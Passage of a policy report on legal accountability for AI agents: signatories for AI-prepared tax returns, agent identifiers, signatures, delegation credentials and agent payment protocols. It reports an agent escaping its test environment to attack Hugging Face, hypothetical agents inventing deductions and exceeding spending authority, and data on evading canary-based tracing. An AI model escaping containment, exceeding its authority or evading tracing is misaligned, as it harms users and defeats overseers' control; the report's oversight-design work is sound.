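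The illustrator would probably get no relief for the error about the studio, because it was obvious. A client whose accountant applied a depreciation rule to the wrong year would have a good chance of avoiding a penalty. If the illustrator's agent made the same mistake, she might still be penalized, even though she would be no better able to spot it than the accountant's client.

### Alert 2026-19

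In June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax professionals, issued its first guidance on generative AI. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), practitioners must thoroughly review anything an AI wrote before it goes to a client or the IRS, and must verify its facts, citations and calculations. They must also understand how their tools work and where they fail. Relying on a system's conclusion in written advice may be unreasonable if nobody can see how the system reached it.

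Firms must also train staff, monitor accuracy and vet any outside AI tool before using it, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* says practitioners are fully responsible for work done with AI. Peck (2026), in *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?*, observes that the office applied existing duties to AI and created no new ones.

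Those duties come from Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who practise before the IRS, which cover attorneys, certified public accountants, enrolled agents and a few smaller groups. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026), issued by the same office four months before the alert, explained that merely preparing returns, even for pay, is not practice. The alert therefore does not cover unenrolled preparers, except those who accepted the Circular 230 duties by joining the voluntary filing season programme.

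The alert also doesn't resolve the illustrator's case, because nobody in it is a practitioner. The alert doesn't require the deployer to review anything, and the illustrator has no professional training in reviewing filings. Congress would probably have to fix this, because the office could not do so by rewriting the alert. The office's power comes from the statute on representatives that the court read narrowly in *Loving*, and a software company that fills in forms is no more a representative than a bookkeeper is.

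### User, deployer, developer or licensed reviewer

A drafter starting from scratch has four candidates to answer for an agent's filing. The last column of the table covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

| Candidate | Control over the error | Ability to pay | Ease of identification | Open-weight model run at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can correct facts about their own life, but rarely the law | Often low | Already named on the filing | Answers alone |
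| Deployer | Sets the agent's instructions, tools and checks, and usually holds the log | Usually good, but uncertain for a start-up | Easy if registered, otherwise absent from the filing | The user takes this role |
| Developer | Shapes the model's general behaviour but may never see the filing | Usually the best | Few large companies, but the filing does not show whose model did the work | Perhaps known, but cannot monitor or stop the use |
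| Licensed reviewer | Can stop whatever a real review would catch | Limited without insurance | Easy, through a PTIN or licence | Present only if the user hires one |

The user is already responsible, so naming her as the only signatory would change nothing, and 5,000 taxpayers would each still have to explain a studio they hadn't made up.

The deployer looks like the best default, because one change to its agent can prevent the same error on every later return. Some companies already accept part of this responsibility by contract. The Trusted Professional reported in 2024 that tax software companies guarantee the accuracy of the final return and help customers who are audited because of the AI's bad advice. The main weakness of this default is that a start-up may close before an audit begins, so a rule might require insurance or a bond. A deployer abroad still counts as a preparer, since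 the regulation applies wherever the work happens, but the IRS may struggle to collect from it.

When different companies develop the model and deploy the agent, it makes more sense to hold the deployer responsible first and let it recover from the developer through their contract. The argument for holding the developer responsible is that a fault in its model can affect every deployer that uses it. The developer might even be a tax return preparer under current law, because the definition includes a person whose advice to another preparer makes completing the return a clerical matter. But that person must know, or have reason to know, that their contribution is a substantial part of the return, and a company that sells access to a general model may not know that its output went on a tax form at all.

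Open-weight models make it harder to hold anyone but the user responsible for a filing. If the illustrator downloads a model and connects it to her browser, she is her own deployer. If she bought a ready-made tax agent to run at home, the seller would be in nearly the same position as the company in Ruling 85-189 and could owe a penalty for building in tax rules incorrectly. If she got the agent free from an open-source project, nobody was paid, so there is probably no preparer. A rule could hold sellers of packaged agents responsible, but in the other cases it would have to hold the user responsible.

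### When a reviewer only lends a name

A licensed human is the most familiar kind of signatory, but a deployer might hire one just to take the blame. Suppose an enrolled agent signs 400 AI-prepared returns in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, too little to find out whether someone has a home studio, so the signature makes the returns look safer than they are. If the IRS finds an error, it penalises the enrolled agent, while the deployer keeps the subscription income and the software.

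Existing rules allow quite light review. The Treasury Department's *Other assessable penalties with respect to the preparation of tax returns* gives the example of an accounting firm whose partner must make the final review and sign. The thoroughness of that review may depend on how complex the return is and how far the partner trusts his staff. This is reasonable when trained colleagues have already checked the facts and the arithmetic. With an agent, the signer's brief review may be the only time a person looks at the return.

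In another of the Treasury's examples, a worker in Los Angeles interviews a client, classifies the information and sends a worksheet to a company in Seattle. An employee there checks that the worksheet is complete, and a computer produces the return. The worker in Los Angeles must sign because he made the substantive decisions. A reviewer who only confirms that an agent has filled every box resembles the employee in Seattle, who does not sign.

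The case for a hired signatory is that a reviewer who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse bad work, and that an honest review can catch many errors. In the system that Srinivasan and colleagues described, accountants still had to make substantial corrections six weeks after launch. Hired signatories fail because they have too many returns to review, and a rule can limit that number. The rule could require the deployer to record how long each review took and what the reviewer changed, and let the IRS reject a signature from someone who clearly had no time to read the return.

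It should also keep the deployer liable alongside the reviewer, as in Ruling 85-187. Current rules only partly support this. The IRS can penalise a firm that disregarded its own review procedures through wilfulness, recklessness or gross indifference, but it can penalise only one individual within the firm for each mistaken position. Some commenters on the one-individual rule in 2008 feared that nobody would look at the return as a whole.

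Even genuine human review may be too expensive to require for everyone. If the illustrator pays $20 for the agent and $150 for the review, she might as well hire the bookkeeper. The rule should probably accept either human review or the deployer's own signature.

### What agency law offers

Legal scholars have looked for an answer in the law of agency, which governs one person (the agent) acting for another (the principal) with the principal's consent and under their control. The agent owes the principal duties of care and loyalty, and the agent's authorized acts bind the principal. The shared name "agent" is not by itself a reason to apply these rules to AI agents.

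The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Cheong and co-authors, warns against that. Software cannot hold property, make agreements or lose a licence, so it cannot owe legal duties in any useful sense. It also cannot give a user undivided loyalty, because the model's trainer, the host and the company that builds the product all shape its behaviour before the user types anything. If the deployer of the illustrator's agent also sells loans against expected refunds, it has a reason to prefer an agent that finds large refunds, though she may assume the agent works only for her.

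Cheong and co-authors conclude that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would take full responsibility for what its AI does. They add that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability. A signatory rule should therefore bar the deployer from shifting the government's penalty onto the user by contract.

The paper finds no agency relationship when a tool acts under the user's own name, as when the coding assistant Cursor updates someone's blog. The illustrator's agent also filed under her name. On that view, a company that keeps its agent invisible is less likely to owe the user an agent's duties, and a drafter would want the opposite.

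In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) also reject applying agency law directly. They treat it as a specification that lists the harms engineers should design against. To stop an agent exceeding its authority, they rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), the defined channels through which programs send requests to each other. They would also train models to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science. Agents would have to explain themselves so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. In the illustrator's case, a filing service could refuse a new deduction until she had confirmed it. That could prevent many errors, but it does not settle who pays for the rest.

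Daniel Gervais and John Nay come closest to the question of blame. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise their proposal, which separates an AI's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court can treat what the system did as the act of a developer, deployer or user without calling the system a person. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional:

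- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win trust
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where it was in use, including whether its users were vulnerable

This could matter for preparer penalties, which are much higher for wilful or reckless conduct than for an unreasonable position. A bookkeeper who makes up a studio has plainly acted wilfully. When an agent does it, the IRS would need evidence about the deployer, for example that it knew the agent was inventing deductions and left it running. The five factors would help organise that evidence, but as Lee and colleagues point out, they are not yet a recognised legal test.

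In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's claim that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them dispute causation, foreseeability and shares of fault.

The tax rules avoid much of this trouble because they never depended on agency. In *Loving* the court wrote that "tax-return preparers are not agents", yet Congress had penalised preparers for decades. A drafter can likewise impose a duty on whoever runs the AI system without first deciding whose agent the system is.

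### A procedure for choosing

These steps follow the 1985 test, with changes where it fits AI agents badly. They are a proposal, and no current US tax rule works this way.

1. *Check whether the agent made a determination.* If it only typed in what the user had decided, the user alone answers for the contents. If it chose a fact, an amount or a legal treatment that affects what the user owes or receives, continue.
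2. *Look for a professional who took on the filing.* If there is one, that person signs after a real review. The deployer remains liable for its system's own errors.
3. *If there is no professional, look for a deployer.* The company that runs the agent signs with a company number, which it must register for. If it only sold a packaged program that runs on the user's computer, it answers for errors in the program but does not sign.
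4. *If there is no deployer either, the user answers.* This covers open-weight models that people set up for themselves.
5. *Turn to the developer last.* It would have to hand over information about a fault in its model, and would owe a penalty if it knew of the fault and concealed it.

Whether a deployer is paid is a poor test for agents, so the duty to sign should depend on how many filings the agent makes. One possible cut-off is ten filings a year for other people, the number above which human preparers must generally file electronically. This would exempt a daughter who sets up an agent for her father but cover a free service with 50,000 users. Penalty rules should add up identical errors across filings. Otherwise, a deployer could repeat an error in 5,000 filings and stay under a $10,000 limit in each one.

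Free services for poorer people deserve some protection. Current law exempts volunteers in the IRS's tax assistance programme and clinics for low-income taxpayers that charge no more than a nominal fee. But a complete exemption would make these services' mistakes untraceable. It would be better to require a charity's agent to carry an identifier and keep a log, but penalise the charity only for reckless or deliberate errors. Even then, some small charities may decide that registration is not worth the trouble.

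In the illustrator's case, the agent made a determination when it claimed the studio. She had no accountant, so the deployer signs and can owe a penalty. She still owes the missing tax, but should not be penalised for legal errors she could not have recognised. If the log shows that she told the agent she had a studio, and nothing in her papers gave reason to doubt it, the deployer has a defence but she does not. If she ran the model at home, she is responsible for everything.

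The woman who applied for rent support is a harder case. Her agent found a lease with one name on it and made a factual determination that she lived alone. No professional was involved. Suppose a charity offers the tool on its website and a software company runs it. The company should sign, because it can make the agent ask who lives in the household. The charity's name should appear as a contact, since she knows the charity and has probably never heard of the company.

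She would still have to repay the eight months of extra support, much as the illustrator must pay the missing tax. But the benefit office could read the log before accusing her of fraud and see that the agent never asked about her son. If the same question is missing from other applications, the office could find and correct them before the overpayments build up. The company would pay a penalty if it had known of the gap and done nothing, and otherwise it would have to fix the form. None of this gives her the money to repay, so the rule might also let the office recover part of the overpayment from the company when the error was entirely the agent's.

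## Attaching a traceable identifier to an agent's action

The benefit office cannot recover anything from the company behind the agent until it knows which company that is, and the IRS has the same problem with the illustrator's deployer. An identifier on the filing would solve this, but a drafter first has to decide what the identifier refers to.

### What to number

An identifier could refer to the model, the product, the running session, the user or the authorisation. The IRS would learn something different about the imaginary home studio from each.

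| What the number refers to | What the IRS learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which developer's model, and which version, worked on the return | Which of many products built on that model filed it |
| Product | Which company's agent filed the return, and which other returns it filed | What happened in this session |
| Session | Which log to ask the deployer for | Whether the user had allowed the agent to file |
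| User | Who the taxpayer is, which the return already shows | Whether an agent took part |
| Authorisation | What the illustrator let the agent do, and until when | Whether the figures are right |

The product number would make it possible to find the other 5,000 studios. When the IRS wants to know who is to blame, it can use the session number to find the log.

The idea of numbering single sessions comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares this to aviation, where all Boeing 747s share a design but each has its own tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. Its unit is the *instance*, roughly one chat session with one user. The paper suggests an identifier that combines a system number with an instance number, which would cover two rows of the table.

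The ID would also carry or link to other information, such as the developer's description of the system and a record of past incidents. It would list any instances that created the agent and any that the agent created. If the illustrator's agent started a second agent to read her bank statements, and it misread them, an investigator could follow the link between the two agents. Users can break these links, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

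Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on each agent's requests. A cap would discourage an agent that sends spam, but it would do little in tax, where each person files once a year. The 5,000 returns would come from 5,000 accounts, none of which would reach the cap. A tax rule would need to penalise the deployer for leaving the number off.

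### Keys, signatures and certificates

Anyone can copy a plain serial number. If the deployer's number were 4471, a rival's agent could put 4471 on its own returns. A cryptographic signature makes this much harder.

The deployer's software generates a *key pair*, two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a return, it calculates a *hash*, a short number that depends on every character in the file. Changing the studio expense from $4,200 to $4,300 would produce a different hash. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

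A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the return's hash is 4. The deployer calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The IRS calculates 16³, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the return so that its hash became 5, the IRS would still get 4 and would see that the two didn't match. This key is useless in practice because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor.

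The check shows that the holder of the private key signed the return, but it doesn't identify the holder. To do that, the IRS needs a *certificate*, a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company. A trusted body signs the certificate with its own key. The IRS could issue certificates itself, as it already issues EFINs.

If someone steals the key or the company loses its approval, the issuer *revokes* the certificate by announcing that it is no longer valid. This only helps if recipients check for revocation before they accept a filing. Certificates also expire, and a short validity period limits the damage when a recipient doesn't check.

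The deployer has to sign the return and the identifier together. Otherwise someone could copy a genuine identifier from one return to another, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing.

### One filing from start to finish

The illustrator's PIN shows that she agreed to a filing, but not that she let an agent make it or what limits she set. A *delegation credential* would record both the permission and the limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The design uses three signed records, or tokens, one each for the user, the agent and the delegation.

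Applied to the illustrator's return, it could work like this. The steps are a sketch and not an existing IRS service.

1. *The user authorises.* She logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is, and it issues her user token.
2. *The agent gets an identity.* The deployer registers the agent with the same provider, probably in the background. The agent token carries the agent's number and public key.
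3. *She issues the delegation credential.* It refers to both tokens and says that this agent may submit one federal return for 2026, may not change the bank account for her refund, and must stop on 15 April. Her phone holds her private key and signs when she taps a button.
4. *The agent signs the submission.* Its software hashes the finished return, signs the hash and attaches the tokens.
5. *The recipient verifies.* The filing website or the IRS checks that the signature matches the return, that it trusts whoever issued the tokens, that the delegation covers this form, and that nobody has revoked anything.
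6. *Both sides keep a log.* The IRS stores the agent's number with the return. The deployer stores the session, including which document supports each figure.
7. *Someone revokes the credential.* This should happen once the IRS has accepted the return. If the IRS rejects it over a typing error, the agent needs its authority for longer, so the rule should say whether the credential stays valid or the illustrator must renew it.

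The imaginary studio would pass every check in step 5, because nobody has altered the return, the agent is genuine and the illustrator did let it file. The agent number helps later, if an examiner disallows the studio and looks for other returns with the same number.

A delegation credential could prevent some errors, but probably not this one. South and colleagues distinguish limits on what an agent can reach, such as a form or a bank account, from limits on what it should do. Ordinary software can enforce a ban on changing bank details but can't easily enforce an instruction like "claim only real deductions". They consider a language model's reading of such an instruction too unreliable to be the only safeguard, so they suggest having a model translate the user's wishes into formal rules that the user then approves.

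Another proposal is to have the system ask the user before unusual or risky steps. If the agent had to ask about every deduction without a supporting document, the illustrator would probably have caught the studio deduction. But people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them, so the agent should ask only about figures it cannot trace to a document.

An agent can also exceed its authority if that authority changes after the agent checks it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a limit of $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An AI agent that works on a tax return for a week should check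 its authority again just before it files.

### Who issues the number

The filing above depends on a central identity provider. The agent's owner can instead create a *decentralised identifier* from a public key without asking anyone. The identifier leads to a document, often on a blockchain, that contains the public key and instructions for reaching the agent. The owner proves control of the identifier by signing with the private key. Other organisations can then issue *verifiable credentials*, which are signed claims about the agent, such as a statement that the IRS has approved the company that runs it.

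*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that central numbering suits agents badly because people can copy, split and retire them at machine speed across platforms with no common registrar. Its proposed framework combines the agent's key with a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour and a time-limited delegation from a human. The behavioural record is meant to catch an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. A key alone would not reveal the switch, since the same key can sign the work of either model.

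Their argument is weaker for tax returns, because the IRS is already a common registrar. Another serious weakness of free identifiers is that a deployer whose number attracts audits can make a new one. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An office that counted those agents' identifiers would badly overestimate the number of people involved.

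Self-issued numbers make more sense for a shop that takes orders from agents all over the world, though coverage would still be patchy. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but people who host agents themselves have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to find one.

Verifiable credentials could still be useful alongside a central register, because the holder can show one claim and withhold the rest. The illustrator could prove to a filing website that her agent had permission to file without revealing her other accounts. South and colleagues note that ordinary login systems have better-tested tools for renewal and revocation, and they expect that combining these systems with verifiable credentials will be most practical.

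### How organisations lose track of the user

Even if an identifier leads to the right organisation, tracing the action within it can fail. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this happens, all of which could affect the woman who applied for rent support.

- The charity's six caseworkers might all use the agent through one shared account, so the log shows that the charity submitted her form but not who asked for it.
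- One agent might serve many applicants without recording whose request each step belonged to.
- The agent might have its own number, but nothing in the charity's identity system connects that number to a person who answers for it.

Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist to prevent these failures of control. An organisation can give each agent its own credentials, record the principal for each task and name an owner for each agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 OpenID Foundation white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, suggests that some of this is less settled. Its open problems include agents that act for several users and agents that delegate to other agents.

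Ordinary login systems also make it harder to identify which agent acted. According to a draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, the standard OpenID Connect field for a login's subject names the user, not the agent. If the woman has one agent applying for rent support and another managing her email, a website that relies on that field can't tell them apart.

The trail can also break between organisations, because the charity's log stops where the software company's begins. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that shows any tampering. The benefit office could then see that the charity passed on the lease correctly and that the company's agent wrongly concluded the woman lived alone.

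*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a framework for machine identities in which every AI identity has a designated human owner. This role resembles the Responsible Official behind an EFIN and could fail in the same way if a company names someone who has no say over what the agent does. The framework's requirement that the owner bear genuine accountability is meant to prevent this, but it is harder to check than to write into a rule.

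### Tracing an agent afterwards

Some agents will arrive with no identifier. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test. The attack traffic did not identify OpenAI, and nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected.

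Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, recount the incident and propose a way to trace an agent without requiring it to carry a number. Their method relies on the fact that most capable agents use a model on a vendor's servers, so whatever the agent reads tends to end up in that vendor's logs. It has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, in something the agent will read.
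2. The investigator notes when the agent read it and asks each vendor to search a narrow period around that time.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that period.
4. The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions, each linked to a customer account. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result to the investigator.

The simplest canary is an odd string of characters, such as a made-up reference code. When operators weren't trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code they had put into conversations and test servers. But some agents summarise a web page before the model sees it, which can remove the code, and an operator who wants to avoid being traced can reword everything.

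For such operators, the researchers use features of the content's meaning or form, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. A single feature, such as an angry caller, proves little because it appears in many sessions. The investigator therefore secretly picks several features from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

They tested this on artificial conversations, real web pages and an agent attempting 15 hacking challenges. In the results below, the investigator planted five features. The vendor needed to find three of them in a conversation, or four in the other two settings. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any listed feature that appeared. The operator did not know which five the investigator had chosen.

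| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The error rates in the last column matter a great deal when a vendor has many active conversations. If 10,000 were active during the search period, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. With nine planted features and a requirement to find six, the rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the vendor then found only 79% of marked conversations. The matches give an investigator a shortlist, and penalising anyone on a match alone would be reckless. The results for web pages and hacking challenges may also somewhat overstate the detector's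 accuracy, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more to work with.

In a test with nine planted features, evasion by targeted rewriting roughly doubled the length of messages and removed 27% of the numbers in them. Such changes would hardly be acceptable in a tax form filled in by an agent. An operator could instead discard anything that contained too many features from the list, but at the strict conversation setting this also discarded 84% of unmarked conversations.

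A filing website could easily use the simple version. Any text that is unique within the search period can serve as a canary, so a session code on the page would work, and the IRS already receives the time of submission. If an examiner questioned the studio, the IRS could ask vendors to search their logs for that code. But an audit may start a year or more after the filing, and by then the vendor may have deleted the log.

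The search would also lead first to whoever pays for access to the model. If the deployer rents the model from a vendor, the vendor's records identify the deployer, which then has to find the illustrator's session in its own log. If she runs an open-weight model on her laptop, there is no vendor log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method.

### A number on every filing, or a search on request

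Putting an ID on every filing reveals something about every user, including those who did nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that businesses could track an agent's ID from site to site, much as they track people with cookies. Hackers could steal the deployer's list of the user behind each ID, and a government could demand it. Companies could also use IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

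A traceable identifier would reveal little new about the illustrator, because her tax return already contains her name and Social Security number. The privacy risk is greater for the man buying a water filter, since a permanent agent number would let shops link his orders. The deployer could prevent most of this linking by using a constant company number and a new session number for each task. The shop could then complain to the deployer, but only the deployer could connect the session to the man.

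Searching logs on request spares users the constant disclosure, but it requires vendors to keep logs of what agents read. Each search covers every session in the period, and most of those sessions belong to people unconnected to the case. Under the protocol, the vendor runs the search itself and does not show the investigator unrelated sessions.

Chocron and colleagues would accept search requests from law enforcement, platform abuse teams, infrastructure providers and other accountable organisations. The IRS could therefore probably request a search, but a victim such as the woman with the rent application would have to go through one of these organisations. The vendor would check that each request had a legitimate basis and record it for later audit.

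Under a signatory rule, the vendor has a reason not to find a match, because it could lose a customer, or face a penalty if it is also the deployer. The protocol assumes that vendors search honestly. That is reasonable for a first design, but a law shouldn't rely on it. A regulator or court should decide disputed requests and be able to check a search that found nothing. Putting a number on every filing requires less of this oversight, because the deployer's name is already known and only access to the log could be disputed.

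The two methods also miss different cases. A required number can't identify an agent if the deployer leaves it off, and nobody will request a search for a harm they haven't noticed. A $4,200 home studio looks ordinary on one freelancer's return, but a product number would let the IRS notice the same studio on thousands of returns. It therefore seems sensible to require the number on all agent filings and reserve searches for cases where the IRS suspects an undeclared agent.

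### Standards in progress

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet settled how to identify agents. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comments by 2 April on what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project.

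NIST has since released a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It also began a series of blog posts on agent identity. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in late October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines are not specific to agents, but they matter here because someone who stole the illustrator's delegation token might be able to file in her name.

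Industry proposals differ on whether an agent's identity should be temporary or persistent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) favours a short-lived identity for each agent, because agents come and go quickly and may serve many users at once. *Who Governs the Machine?* favours a persistent one. For filings, a permanent company number combined with a temporary session number would give investigators most of what they need from both approaches.

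Guidance for companies is converging on a principle of traceable identity, under which each agent has a unique identifier and credentials that cover only its task, expire after a set time and cannot pass to another agent. A recipient can then check whom it is dealing with, an investigator can trace an action afterwards, and someone can step in when an agent malfunctions. Under the same principle, deployers should renew an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes. This would matter to the IRS if the studios began to appear after an update.

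The internet's standards bodies have made the most progress on web traffic. The IETF has published a standard for signing web requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses it, so a website can confirm that a request came from that product. Reid and colleagues recommend such markers even where recipients do not yet require them. The markers identify the product, but not the user who sent it or what that user authorised. The draft on login fields, which is only a proposal, would address part of that gap.

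None of these standards was written for tax returns or benefit forms, so a drafter should avoid naming a particular protocol in the rule. The rule could instead require a signature that covers the whole filing, a certificate that the recipient can check, and a way to revoke that certificate.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A tax return that lists an imaginary studio is false even if it is signed. Chan and colleagues distinguish verifying an ID from verifying the information in it, because an honest author can sign a mistake. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published description of the system. An ID that linked to that description could have passed every cryptographic check and still given the reader outdated information.

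The same is true of logs. When an organisation signs a record of what its agent did, the signature shows that the organisation committed itself to that version of events, but it "does not prove the action happened", as Reid and colleagues put it. That commitment is still useful to the IRS, because the organisation could not easily claim later that its agent had filed a different return.

The deployer could claim, sometimes truthfully, that someone had stolen its key. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. If the IRS receives a return with a valid delegation credential in the illustrator's name, she should still have a chance to show that she never issued it.

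A certificate also doesn't show whether the company can pay, since a shell company with no assets can hold a valid key. If the rule requires insurance or a bond, the body that issues certificates could ask for proof of it and revoke the certificate if the coverage lapsed. The coverage would have to last longer than the certificate, because the IRS may question a return years after the agent signed it.

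## Authorising payments made by agents

When a card payment goes wrong, the buyer can often pass the loss to someone else. Before a shop can accept cards, a bank has to sign it up, give it a merchant number and take responsibility to the card network for its sales. If a customer disputes a charge, the customer's bank can pull the money back through the network, and which side takes the loss depends on the network's rules. Shops with too many disputes risk fines or removal.

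Companies building payments for AI agents could therefore start from a system that already identified the seller and divided up the losses. However, that system did not identify the agent or record what the buyer had allowed. The documentation for AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google launched in September 2025, explains that today's payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website.

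### One purchase under AP2

A man asked an agent for a water filter under $40 and got a $210 six-pack for a different refrigerator. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is built around two signed records, called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the buyer is away. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

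His order could have gone like this:

1. *The buyer sets limits.* The agent turns his request into a pair of *open* mandates, for one filter that fits his model and at most $40 from his card. He reviews them on a trusted screen and signs. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, open mandates must contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. *The shop makes an offer.* It states the item, price and delivery terms, and signs them.
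3. *The agent accepts.* It uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for this particular order. The Checkout Mandate has to contain the shop's signed terms, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies, so neither side can later swap in a different price.
4. *The recipients check.* The agent presents the open and closed mandates together, and the recipients compare the order with every limit the man set.
5. *The money moves.* AP2 plays no part in this step. The shop's payment processor charges the card in the usual way.
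6. *Everyone keeps receipts.* Each mandate has a matching receipt, and the parties can use these records as evidence in a dispute.

If the man has his phone in his hand when the order is ready, he can approve the final version himself.

The $210 order would fail at step 4 because it exceeds the limit. A single $38 filter for the wrong refrigerator would fail only if the open mandate named the model in a form that software can compare with the shop's listing. If the agent had put the wrong model number in the mandate at step 1, and the man had signed without reading it, the purchase would pass every check, and he would have the same problem as the illustrator with less money at stake.

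### Visa, Mastercard and a common standard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, begins earlier, when an agent first arrives at a shop's website. Many shops filter out automated visitors to stop scrapers and card thieves, and a shopping agent can look like either. Under Visa's scheme, an approved agent signs its web requests, using the same internet standard as ChatGPT's agent, and marks whether it is browsing or paying. The shop looks up the agent's public key to check the signature, then decides whether to let the agent continue.

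Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token, a substitute card number tied to that agent and to the permissions the buyer granted. A thief who copied the token would find it hard to use elsewhere, and the bank that issued the card can tell that an agent made the payment. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes as an auditable record of what an agent was told to do and when.

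When Google launched AP2, it said more than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, PayPal and Etsy (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*). In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) then set up a working group on how agents prove their identity, and began work on payment specifications that draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warned that without strong guardrails, agent payments could become fragmented and leave accountability unclear.

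In 2026 the industry was still writing its common standard, and a list of supporters is weak evidence of how many purchases carry a mandate. An agent that works in the buyer's own browser and pays with a saved card, as the man's agent did, doesn't need any of these schemes.

### Who loses the $210

His first problem is that he probably has a binding contract with the shop. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), the act generally places responsibility on the user. In one of the law firm's examples, which is close to his case, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool buys a pair from the UK for £250.

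The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with an automated system that gives them no chance to correct an error. His agent clicked through an ordinary checkout page, which does give that chance.

He might blame the company behind the agent, but Proskauer points out that the terms for early agent products disclaimed responsibility and asked users to cover claims arising from their use. He would have a better argument if the company had steered purchases towards a preferred retailer. The official comments on UETA find the buyer's intention in the "programming and use of the machine", which assumes that the programmer and the user want the same thing, and that may not hold when the company steers purchases.

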